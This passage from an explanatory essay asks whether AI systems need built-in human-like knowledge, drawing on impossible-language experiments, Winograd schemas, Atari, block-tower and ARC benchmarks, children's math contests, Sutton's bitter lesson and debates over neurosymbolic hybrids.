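- *Counting.* The verb loses its ending, and a marker for singular or plural appears four words later. "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". In the comparison language the marker comes straight after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf".

They measured learning by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Ordinary English had lower perplexity than every shuffled language throughout training. Random shuffling was hardest to learn, followed by shuffling that depended on length. Shuffling within small groups was harder when the groups were larger. Reversed languages were much closer to English, and the counting languages differed only slightly from their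 comparison language.

Kallini and colleagues therefore looked more closely at the counting languages. Models trained on these languages learned to predict the marker four words after the verb, but less confidently than models trained on the comparison language predicted it right after the verb. The researchers also copied internal activity from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, to find where the network represented number. All the models learned much the same mechanism, but the comparison model learned it sooner.

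This is good evidence against the claim that networks learn every language equally easily. An earlier experiment by Mitchell and Bowers (2020), the only one Chomsky had cited, found that recurrent networks trained on reversed and otherwise unnatural text learned to match verbs with their subjects accurately. But high accuracy after training doesn't show that the unnatural languages were as easy to learn as natural ones.

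It is less clear that GPT-2 prefers natural languages for the same reason people do. Chomsky distinguishes rules that refer to phrases from rules that count words. The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that Kallini and colleagues had not compared impossible languages with ones based on phrases. In the test of counting languages, for example, a marker straight after the verb has no more to do with phrases than one four words later. It is just nearer to the verb, and Kallini and colleagues themselves think that GPT-2's preference comes from a bias towards connections between nearby words.

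A fairer comparison would be between a language that puts the marker at the end of the verb's object and one that puts it a fixed number of words after the verb, with the same average distance in both. In "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", the two rules put the marker in the same place, but with a longer object they would not.

*Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the experiments from English to 12 languages and concluded that GPT-2 has some human-like biases, though weaker than people's. The model could largely tell real languages from their altered versions, but it didn't perfectly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones.

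### Why children need so much less

Griffiths and colleagues take the models' need for data as a sign that they lack human inductive biases. Networks trained on child-sized data fail on the constructions that Chomsky singled out. This would be expected if children have a bias specifically for grammar, but also if they have a general tendency to group things into wholes and parts. Babies also seem to have biases towards tracking objects and finding causes, which are not rules of grammar.

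Children might also need fewer words because they have other information to learn from. A child who sees one dog barking and another asleep can work out that "the dog that is barking" refers to one animal, and so treat the phrase as a unit, as Rule B requires. Children born blind learn language too, so sight can't be essential, a point that also applies to LeCun's comparison of visual data. But touch and company may still matter.

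Changing the kind of text has not helped much. GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or on the same amount of Wikipedia. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites work in English, French and German in which training on speech to children did not consistently improve grammar. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reaches a similarly discouraging conclusion about dialogue. But a transcript leaves out the room, the gestures and the parent who answers, so these results are stronger evidence against the benefit of child-directed words than against the benefit of social contact.

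Another suggestion is that most of a child's training already happened during evolution. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can hold two bits, for a total of 750 megabytes at most. LeCun's 20 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes, or 80,000 times as much. So the genome can't contain anything like a record of that much experience, but it could contain a compact bias that makes learning fast. Meta-learning gives networks a bias in a similar way. Evolution therefore explains where an inborn bias might have come from, but not whether the bias is for grammar or for something more general.

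Finally, the networks may be poor learners. Piantadosi predicted in 2023 that networks would learn from small amounts of data after "small architectural tweaks". The BLiMP scores give him some support, since GPT-BERT, which uses a better method but has no built-in grammar, scored higher with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. GPT-BERT's unusual training text can't be the whole reason, because ELC-BERT did nearly as well on the standard text. But the near-chance results on forming questions come from GPT-2 and other ordinary networks, so they don't show how networks using the better methods would do on that task.

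To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could record what some children see and hear over several years, and remove every sentence that fits Rule B but not Rule A. They would then train one plain network on the remaining words and other networks that each have one addition, and test them all on questions like the one about the accordion.

| Addition | What it would mean if this network learned Rule B and the plain one did not |
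|---|---|
| Video, sound and a partner who responds | Richer input can make up for the missing sentences |
| Earlier practice on nested patterns that are not language, such as brackets within brackets | A general bias towards wholes and parts is enough |
| A built-in preference for rules about grammatical phrases | A bias for grammar is enough, and the case for it is stronger if the other additions fail |
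| A better learning method with no preference for nesting | The earlier networks failed because they were poor learners |

If the plain network learned Rule B by itself, Chomsky's best-known example would no longer support inborn grammar. If one of the other networks learned it, that would show one way a child could learn the rule. To find out whether children learn it that way, researchers would also have to compare the network's mistakes during training with children's mistakes at each age.

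## Whether common sense and new problems need human-like starting knowledge

Children seem to have some prior knowledge or ability that lets them learn grammar from relatively few words. Many theorists think people also rely on an existing understanding of objects, causes and other people's aims to interpret ambiguous sentences, play new games and solve unfamiliar puzzles. Researchers have built tests around this idea, often expecting that systems relying on large-scale training alone would fail. Four of these tests have now been used long enough to compare the results with what their designers expected.

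### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, a symbolic AI researcher, disliked Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, because a machine can do well by joking and evading questions. In 2011 he proposed a multiple-choice test based on an example that Terry Winograd had published in 1972. Each question asks which of two things a pronoun refers to, and changing one word changes the answer.

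- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too *big*. What is too big?
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too *small*. What is too small?

The answers are the trophy and the suitcase. The two sentences have the same grammar, so a reader has to know that things fit only inside larger things, much as Bar-Hillel's reader does with the box and the pen. Levesque wanted questions that nobody could answer by counting which words occur together. He thought a machine that got them right would have to use knowledge and reasoning.

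At first the results supported him. The best program in a 2016 contest got 58% right, not far above guessing. But in 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a language model called RoBERTa on about 44,000 similar sentences, written by people paid to write them. It got 90% right on an older set of 273 schemas.

"The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", a 2023 review by Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus and others, accepted that programs had beaten the test, but not that the programs had common sense. Some schemas had turned out to contain clues. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", for instance, "predators" is associated with "lions" in any large collection of text.

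In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave a model credit only when it got both sentences of a pair right. Under this scoring, random guessing gets 25%, and a model that always chooses the trophy gets 0% instead of the 50% it would get under the old scoring. With this and other precautions, popular language models that had no special training on schemas did no better than chance. So much of RoBERTa's 90% probably came from its training on similar sentences. This is good evidence that the test didn't measure what Levesque wanted, but the models were from around 2020, so it doesn't show that later ones, such as the Claude that worked out the toy box, also lack knowledge of sizes.

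### Frostbite

In the Atari game Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding animals and the cold. Lake and colleagues chose it as a challenge when they listed the ingredients of human intelligence. They thought people learn such games quickly because they already understand objects and goals, and can guess what an igloo is for.

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" compared human learning with that of DQN, a DeepMind network that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. DQN played each game for about 924 hours, while a professional games tester practiced for about two. On Frostbite, DQN scored 328 points and the tester scored 4,335. Random play scores about 65, so DQN's gain over random play was (328 − 65) ÷ (4,335 − 65), or 6%, of the tester's gain. Improved versions came close to the tester's score after the same 924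 hours, but after five hours one of them had achieved less than 2% of the tester's gain.

Researchers then began to compete on a benchmark of 26 Atari games that allows 100,000 actions in each game, or about two hours of play per game. In 2021 a system called EfficientZero slightly exceeded the human score on the median game. It learned a model of each game and used it to plan. In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues also reached about human level on average, with a network called BBF that did no planning. BBF was larger than earlier networks and adjusted its weights eight times for every action, so it did far more computation per action.

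Neither system started with any knowledge of objects or goals, so both are good counterexamples to the claim that a machine needs such knowledge to learn games from two hours of play. Frostbite itself was harder for them. EfficientZero scored only about 300, and BBF scored about 2,400, a little over half the tester's score.

Lake and colleagues had also pointed out that a person who knows Frostbite can immediately pursue a new goal, such as getting the lowest score or finishing each level at the last moment. The two-hour benchmark doesn't test this ability. A network that has only learned which actions raise the score would need more training for each new goal, whereas EfficientZero's model of the game might be partly reusable.

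### Block towers

Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed that people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall by running a rough simulation in their heads. Their program reconstructs the scene in three dimensions from a picture, then simulates the next few moments with something like a video game's physics engine.

A block 10 centimetres wide resting on another block will fall if it sticks out over the edge by more than 5 centimetres. If people's estimates of the overhang are normally distributed around the true value, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the block will look unstable 16% of the time when the overhang is 4 centimetres, 50% of the time at 5 centimetres and 84% of the time at 6 centimetres. The program therefore predicts how unsure people will be as well as what they will say. It can also answer new questions without further training, such as whether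 more red or yellow blocks would fall if someone bumped the table.

In January 2025 Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues published tests of GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and other models that accept pictures. The models could name the colours of blocks in a picture, but had trouble matching people's judgements of whether a stack was stable. They also fell short of people on causal reasoning and on working out what others want. The team later trained models on block towers. The models improved at that task, but the improvement didn't carry over reliably to towers that looked different or to other kinds of problem.

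Tenenbaum contrasts these failures with a system from his own group that used a language model to turn descriptions such as "a tall stack of red blocks" into a simulation program. The system predicted people's judgements almost as well as the original program did from pictures. He takes this as support for combining language models with built-in simulation. But his group's system received words, while the models that failed received pictures, so the failures may have come partly from poor vision. The tests also measured agreement with people rather than accuracy about the blocks.

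A study by Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta, also from 2025, bears more directly on whether physical knowledge must be built in. They tested V-JEPA, which had learned only to predict hidden parts of ordinary videos. Using a method from infant research, they showed it pairs of short videos, one physically possible and one impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. They treated a large prediction error as a sign of surprise. On one set of videos, the error was larger for the impossible event 98% of the time. Even a version trained on one week of video did better than chance.

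So a network can learn some of what Spelke called core knowledge from video, but not very robustly. Later that year, another Meta team released IntPhys 2, a set of more complex scenes on which most models scored close to chance and people were almost always right. These results come from models released before 2026. Some picture-based mathematics tests include slightly newer models, and the results suggest that vision remained a weakness.

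### Puzzles made from core knowledge

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that a high score on a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce one by giving the system enough practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. He created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles with coloured grids, to measure this efficiency.

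Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only the core knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. He also gave each puzzle its own rule and kept 200 puzzles secret, so that practice on the others would help as little as possible.

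Language models usually receive the grids as numbers that stand for colours. In this one-row example, 0 is the background, and the intended rule is "keep the longer object".

| | Input | Keep the longer object | Keep the colour with the lower number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 0 2 2 0 5 0 | 0 2 2 0 0 0 | 0 2 2 0 0 0 |
| First test | 0 7 0 4 4 0 | 0 0 0 4 4 0 | 0 0 0 4 4 0 |
| Second test | 0 3 0 8 8 0 | 0 0 0 8 8 0 | 0 3 0 0 0 0 |

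A model that uses the rule about numbers gets the first test right and the second wrong. A person who sees only colours would never think of that rule.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%. In late 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a new set, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks whether o3 used the concepts ARC was meant to test. Her group gave o3, Claude, Gemini and people a simpler set of puzzles called ConceptARC, and asked them to state the rule as well as draw the grid.

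When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. When the models stated a different rule, it often relied on details such as individual colours or the numbers that stood for them. A correct grid is therefore weaker evidence of abstract reasoning in a model than in a person.

#### ARC-AGI-2

Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it, so a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed could still be included. This shows that people can solve all the puzzles, but not that a typical person can.

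The best models scored a few per cent at launch. In the foundation's 2025 contest, which restricts computing power and internet access, the winning program scored 24.03%. By December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which did not have to meet those limits, had scored about 54% on a separate set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the contest's winning score a year later was 91.25%. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives the same score and adds that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

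Keeping the puzzles secret doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones. In 2025 the foundation noticed that Gemini 3 used ARC's usual number for each colour in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. It had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. Such practice makes a high score weaker evidence of how well a system handles new problems. But the secret puzzles have their own rules, so a model can't get 91% just by remembering answers.

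### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces static puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Like Frostbite, it tests how much experience a player needs, but with games the player has never seen.

The foundation therefore counts actions. Under the rules at launch, if a player needed more actions than the human baseline on a level, its score for that level was the ratio of the baseline to its own action count, squared. If the baseline was 10 actions and a model took 20, it got (10/20)², or 25%. So a model could finish many levels and still have a low score.

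| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

#### Why Astra has two scores

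A harness is the program that connects a model to a test. In ARC-AGI-3, it repeatedly sends the model the state of the game and passes the model's chosen action back to the game. The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps between requests.

With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the hidden reasoning behind its earlier moves, and when the record gets too long, the adapter shortens it with a feature called compaction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of these features on GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had solved more than the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six with OpenAI's.

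The difference was just as striking for Astra, which has several settings for how much it reasons before acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from 17.5% to 62.7% across these settings with the Standard harness, and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Astra scored higher with the adapter and reasoning set to "none" than it did without the adapter at the maximum setting.

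The adapter contains no information about the games, so it can't have supplied the solutions. It let Astra build on its own earlier work. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" is therefore fair if it refers to the model together with its memory. But Astra's 99.9% can't be compared with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the site's own launch coverage had made this comparison. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

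Comparing Astra with people seems fairer with the adapter, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as the human baseline. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

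While playing, Astra also invented a shorthand for notes on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". These notes are a kind of symbolic world model. This fits the view of Lake and colleagues that a quick learner needs rich prior knowledge and a model of the situation, but it counts against the further claim that engineers must build these in. In another setup, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and it wrote its own maze solver, but that result came from a hybrid system.

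Astra is efficient only in the number of actions it takes inside a game. Chollet's definition also counts earlier practice, and Astra had vastly more of that than any person, possibly including similar games. The games are also simpler than most real situations, because the same action always has the same effect and each game has a definite goal. The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

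### Good at contests, worse at children's problems

Tenenbaum thinks such successes hide how uneven the models are. He cites GPT-5.2's score of less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. He also cites o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which did as well as the top 0.1% of American high-school students on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, but couldn't play tic-tac-toe.

The children's contest was probably the Mathematical Kangaroo, which has papers for different school years. Researchers at ETH Zurich run MathArena, which tests models on contests like this. Two newsletters reported MathArena scores on the 2025 papers, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) in April and Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, in June. The best scores they reported were as follows.

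| School years | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.8% | GPT-5.5 |
| 3–4 | 89.6% | GPT-5.5 |
| 5–6 | 90.0% | GPT-5.5 |
| 7–8 | 96.7% | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 11–12 | 100% | Claude Opus 4.8 |

By the spring of 2026 the models no longer failed the test for years 3 and 4, but they still did worse on it than on the test for the oldest students. The test for years 3 and 4 normally has 24 questions, so a score of 89.6% means two or three wrong answers. A model that can master unfamiliar games as Astra did can probably handle tic-tac-toe, although ARC-AGI-3 didn't test that game.

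The children's test seems to be hard for models because of its pictures. *M3Kang* (2026), a study of Kangaroo problems in many languages, found that most models do better on picture problems for older students than on those for young children. The problems for young children mainly test whether the solver can see what the picture shows. The harder problems for older students tend to describe the picture in the text as well, so a model can often reason to the answer without the picture.

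*GSM8K-V* (2025) tested this more directly by turning written grade-school math problems into pictures. Gemini 3 Pro solved 95.7% of the written problems and 59.1% of the picture versions, and GPT-5 fell from 95.0% to 30.1%. People solved 91.2% of the picture versions. The arithmetic was the same, so the lower scores reflect a failure to get information out of the pictures and aren't evidence that the models can't do children's mathematics. That failure is a serious weakness in a system meant to act in the physical world, and it may explain some of the trouble with block towers.

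### Giving human tests to machines

A mathematics contest is a reasonable test of a child because a child who can solve the hard problems can nearly always solve the easy ones. *M3Kang* compared models with more than 68,000 young people on 114 problems, and found no significant correlation between how hard each problem was for the models and how hard it was for the students. A model's score on the hardest exam therefore poorly predicts its score on the easiest.

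Mitchell gives several other reasons for caution. The questions may be in the training data, for example. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, found strong signs of this for the 2024 AIME, and now try to test models on new contests as soon as the problems come out. A model can also combine answers to similar questions, or use a clue the designer overlooked. Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany in the early 1900s, appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he was reading people's expressions to know when to stop. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans couldn't answer when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face.

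Mitchell recommends the same kind of control experiment for machines. In one test of analogies, "abc" changes to "abd", and the solver must change "pqrs" in the same way, which gives "pqrt". Mitchell and Martha Lewis made up new alphabets for the test. If "u" comes straight after "s", for instance, the answer becomes "pqru". People did about as well as before, but the GPT models of the time did much worse, so the models' good scores on the ordinary version had depended partly on the familiar alphabet.

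A test can also underestimate what a model understands if it scores only the final answer. When Mitchell's group gave ConceptARC to models as pictures, the models sometimes stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid because they misjudged its size.

The computer scientist Hector Zenil has a broader objection to tests like ARC. In an interview with Nautilus, *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he says that they ask a system to behave like a human, and that behaving like one doesn't prove it is intelligent. He also thinks that judging AI by human standards neglects other kinds of intelligence. These are good reasons not to treat ARC as a measure of all intelligence, but a machine that passes can still help show whether machines need built-in human starting knowledge to solve such puzzles.

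Mitchell's advice also applies to the theories behind the tests. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and most then reached for the helper. Researchers took this as evidence that infants judge how others behave. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only when it had been helped. When they made the climber bounce after being hindered instead, infants preferred the hinderer. The original team disputed this, but in 2024 a much larger replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Infants may lack some of the social knowledge that theorists wanted to give machines, at least at the age the theorists supposed they had it.

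## How much human knowledge large-scale training uses

Before GPT-6 Astra played its first ARC-AGI-3 game, it had trained on a vast amount of text, most of which people wrote. Such systems can still be said to succeed by brute force, because the phrase refers to what designers build in, and a network can learn a lot from people's writing without anyone designing a way for it to use what it learns. What the networks' success means for theories of the mind depends on whether people gave them facts, examples of reasoning or mechanisms.

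### Where people contribute

| Human contribution | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Text | Facts and examples of reasoning |
| Choosing and mixing the data | Nothing new, but it sets how often each kind of fact and example appears |
| Ratings of answers | Judgements about which answers are better |
| Solutions written by experts | Examples of reasoning, and some facts |
| Tasks for reinforcement learning | Problems and a way to score answers, usually without the steps |
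| Architecture | A general mechanism for combining information |

Text supplies far more human knowledge to large-scale training than any other source. A physics textbook contains facts and worked problems, and a network gets better at predicting the text by learning from both. But a network doesn't acquire a mechanism just by training on a description of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku could describe how to carry the one, yet it added 36 and 59 by another method.

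Developers also choose the mix of training data. Meta reported that Llama 3's was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) describes how developers now select training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks. She compares this to symbolic AI, where programmers wrote hundreds of patterns by hand. Developers now sample hundreds of examples of each pattern. This may take similar human effort, but training now determines the procedure, rather than a programmer.

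Ratings can change a model's behaviour a great deal. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 people in 2020 and 2021 to write sample answers and rank the model's answers. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A ranking records which answer people prefer but none of the reasoning that went into the answer.

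DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested whether a model needs experts' solutions to learn to reason. In January 2025 it described R1-Zero, which began as a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek then trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without first training it on worked solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it learned to recheck its own steps. The contest problems may have been in the original text, but the model had that advantage before the reinforcement learning too. So the model could improve without being given worked solutions to the problems it practiced on, though the original text contained many examples of people reasoning.

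People still have to choose the tasks. According to Rogers, Sutskever thinks current reinforcement learning takes more knowledge engineering than learning from text does.

The architecture is the only item in the table that directly supplies a mechanism, and attention works the same way whatever the text is about. Sutton adds that researchers contribute by trying many designs and keeping those that generalise well, since gradient descent does not guarantee good generalisation. This also draws on human knowledge of which networks learn well, which need not include anything about grammar or objects.

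### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many researchers regard language models as the best example of Sutton's bitter lesson. Sutton was less sure in *Richard Sutton*, his September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that the models use massive computation, but said they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects them to reach the limits of the available text and be overtaken by systems that learn from experience, which would be another example of the bitter lesson.

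Sutton uses "experience" to mean acting, seeing what happens and learning from the result. A network that learns from recipes can predict that a cook will write "bake for 40 minutes", but it never bakes a cake and finds it burnt. Sutton argued that such a network learns what a person would say, not what will happen in response to an action. He also said that predicting the next token isn't a real goal, because the prediction doesn't change anything, and that without a goal no action is better than another.

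This is a fair description of learning from text, but it fits reinforcement learning on tasks less well. When a model writes a program that crashes, the crash is a result of the model's own action. Patel mentioned the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a machine can compute the consequences of a mathematical step, but has to discover how the physical world behaves.

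Sutton also said that language models don't adjust when something unexpected happens. Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games from the results of its own moves, so models can now adjust within a task. But a model's weights usually stay fixed once people are using it, and Sutton thinks an intelligent agent should keep changing its weights throughout its life.

#### Imitation as a starting point

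Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, replied that imitating people is a useful way to begin learning from experience. He borrowed Sutskever's comparison of training text to fossil fuels, which are limited but which industry needed to get from water wheels to solar panels. He also pointed out that AlphaGo, which started from human games, was superhuman, though AlphaGo Zero later beat it without them.

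Go is unusually easy for an untrained network to learn by playing against itself, because one side always wins and every game therefore provides something to learn from. An untrained language model given a mathematics problem would choose tokens almost at random. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, it would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 10²⁵ attempts, so it would almost never earn a reward. R1-Zero could learn from its successes because training on text had already brought its accuracy to 15.6%.

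Text also gives a network more to learn from at each step than a score of right or wrong does. Such a score carries at most one bit, even if the attempt was 10,000 tokens long. At Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94, each token of text carries about 2.8 bits that the model didn't predict, or about 28,000 bits over the same length. Much of this is only the writer's choice of words, but the difference is still enormous.

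Sutton told Patel that researchers could always start with human knowledge and then use more scalable methods, but that in practice they get attached to it and lose to people who don't. In a May 2026 lecture reported by The Tech (2026), he said he wants to design a mind that "contains nothing specific to the world".

He offers animals as evidence that this can work, since no one shows a squirrel the right muscle movements. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, answers in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that animals don't start from nothing either. His example is a zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. It can't have learned this by trying out random movements, so evolution must have supplied most of the ability. Karpathy calls learning from text "our crappy evolution", a crude substitute that gives a network somewhere to start. According to Zvi's *On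 Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel objected that evolution supplies a way of finding knowledge and not the knowledge itself. But the zebra's ability to run so soon after birth suggests that evolution supplies some knowledge as well.

Developers have tried to get past the limits of human text by generating more text with models. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton calls this a big mistake. Javed, his former student, argues that human expertise remains the bottleneck because people still decide which data are good. He asks who would make the new data if every engineer at the AI companies went on vacation. He and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

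The evidence so far favours Patel's view of how to begin. Sutton's forecast is about which approach will eventually work best, and nobody can test it until someone builds a general system that learns mainly from experience.

### Whose knowledge counts

Rogers distinguishes two readings of the bitter lesson. The hard reading is that scale is all you need. She doubts that many researchers in her field, language processing, seriously believe this, because large models still state falsehoods and can't reliably separate instructions from the text they are meant to process. The soft reading is that methods that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to methods that rely on computation. Many people think language models confirm the soft reading, but she thinks they may contradict it.

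In his essay, Sutton warned researchers against building in their own knowledge of a task, but he didn't mention the knowledge of the millions of people whose writing a model trains on. Rogers calls this omission a loophole. A chess or Go program can generate any number of games of the same quality, but text has to come from people, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. She concludes that scaling has made language systems more dependent on human knowledge, while giving researchers less control over that knowledge.

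In her slides, Rogers says that model-generated text can improve form but not content. A model can produce thousands of examples of how a summary should look, but it can't supply the facts that belong in one. This is true of a new law or a change in slang, which a model can learn only from people or the world, but not of mathematics, where a program can generate and prove new theorems.

Rogers has shown that language models are a poor example of success without human knowledge. But most theories of the mind don't predict that a machine that learns from people will fail. Children also learn language from other people, so training on text people wrote doesn't disqualify a language model as a counterexample to the claim that every learner needs inborn grammar.

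### Do hybrid systems vindicate symbols?

Many current systems also use symbolic programs while they work. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, argues that this proves him right about neurosymbolic, or hybrid, systems. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2018 that progress had come from taking in data and "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus replies that companies now put programs inside, because their models can write and run Python code.

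He relied heavily on the scores of xAI's Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them, according to Scientific American. But the tools included web search as well as code, and looking up a fact has little to do with symbolic reasoning. Four months later, Google reported 37.5% without tools for Gemini 3 Pro, so a better network without tools almost matched Grok 4 with them.

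Marcus went further after the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he describes a central file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points and says that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. But almost all software is full of if-then statements. Supporting his claim would require testing the same model without this code and the same code with a weaker model, and Marcus reports neither test.

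#### The calculator comparison

Other people don't think this supports symbolic theories. *Nature*'s report on hybrids, reprinted as Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, compares a language model that uses symbolic code to a person with a calculator. Using a calculator doesn't show that a person's brain works like one, and a network's use of Python doesn't show that the network itself works by manipulating symbols, which is what Newell and Simon's hypothesis requires.

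The comparison is weaker against Marcus's engineering claim that a capable machine needs symbols somewhere. In 2022 Luyu Gao and colleagues measured how much the calculator helps. In their system, PAL, OpenAI's Codex wrote a short Python program for each school mathematics problem, and an ordinary interpreter ran it.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Codex writes a program and Python runs it | 72.0% |
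| Codex writes a program and works out the result itself | 23.2% |
| Codex reasons in ordinary words, with no program | 65.6% |

In PAL, Codex had to work out which calculations to do, and a Python interpreter did them. PAL needed the interpreter, because the method mostly failed without it. But Codex solved nearly as many problems when it reasoned in words instead, so another design may not need an interpreter.

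#### What each part of AlphaGeometry contributes

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry is a better example for Marcus, because its engineers wrote rules specifically for geometry. Trieu Trinh and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024. Suppose the problem is to prove that a triangle *ABC* with *AB* = *AC* has equal angles at *B* and *C*.

1. Someone translates the problem into a formal language.
2. A symbolic engine applies its rules and derives everything it can. In this example, that isn't enough for a proof.
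3. A language model suggests adding something to the diagram, such as a point *D* halfway between *B* and *C*.
4. The engine tries again. Triangles *ABD* and *ACD* now have three pairs of equal sides, so the angles at *B* and *C* are equal.

If the engine still can't finish the proof, the language model suggests another point. It learned to do this without any human proofs. The researchers had the engine generate about 100 million theorems with proofs from random diagrams, and trained the model on these. Where a proof used a point that the theorem didn't mention, the model learned to suggest that point.

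Trinh and colleagues then tested different combinations of parts on 30 olympiad problems.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Geometric rules | 7 |
| Geometric rules and algebra | 14 |
| The same, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| The same, with points chosen by handwritten rules of thumb | 18 |
| The full system, with points suggested by the trained network | 25 |

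An average gold medallist would have solved about 26. The symbolic engine solves almost half the problems by itself, so what its designers built in matters a great deal. With the trained network added, it solves 11 more, compared with four more when handwritten rules of thumb are added instead. Learning beat human knowledge on the part of the task that calls for insight, as Sutton would expect, but the network had learned from proofs produced by a hand-built engine.

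The table can't show whether a network needs such an engine. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad. Each solved five of the six problems, including the one on geometry, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language without a formal proof checker. The companies published few details and may have used symbolic programs in training, but a model clearly doesn't need the engine while it is solving olympiad problems.

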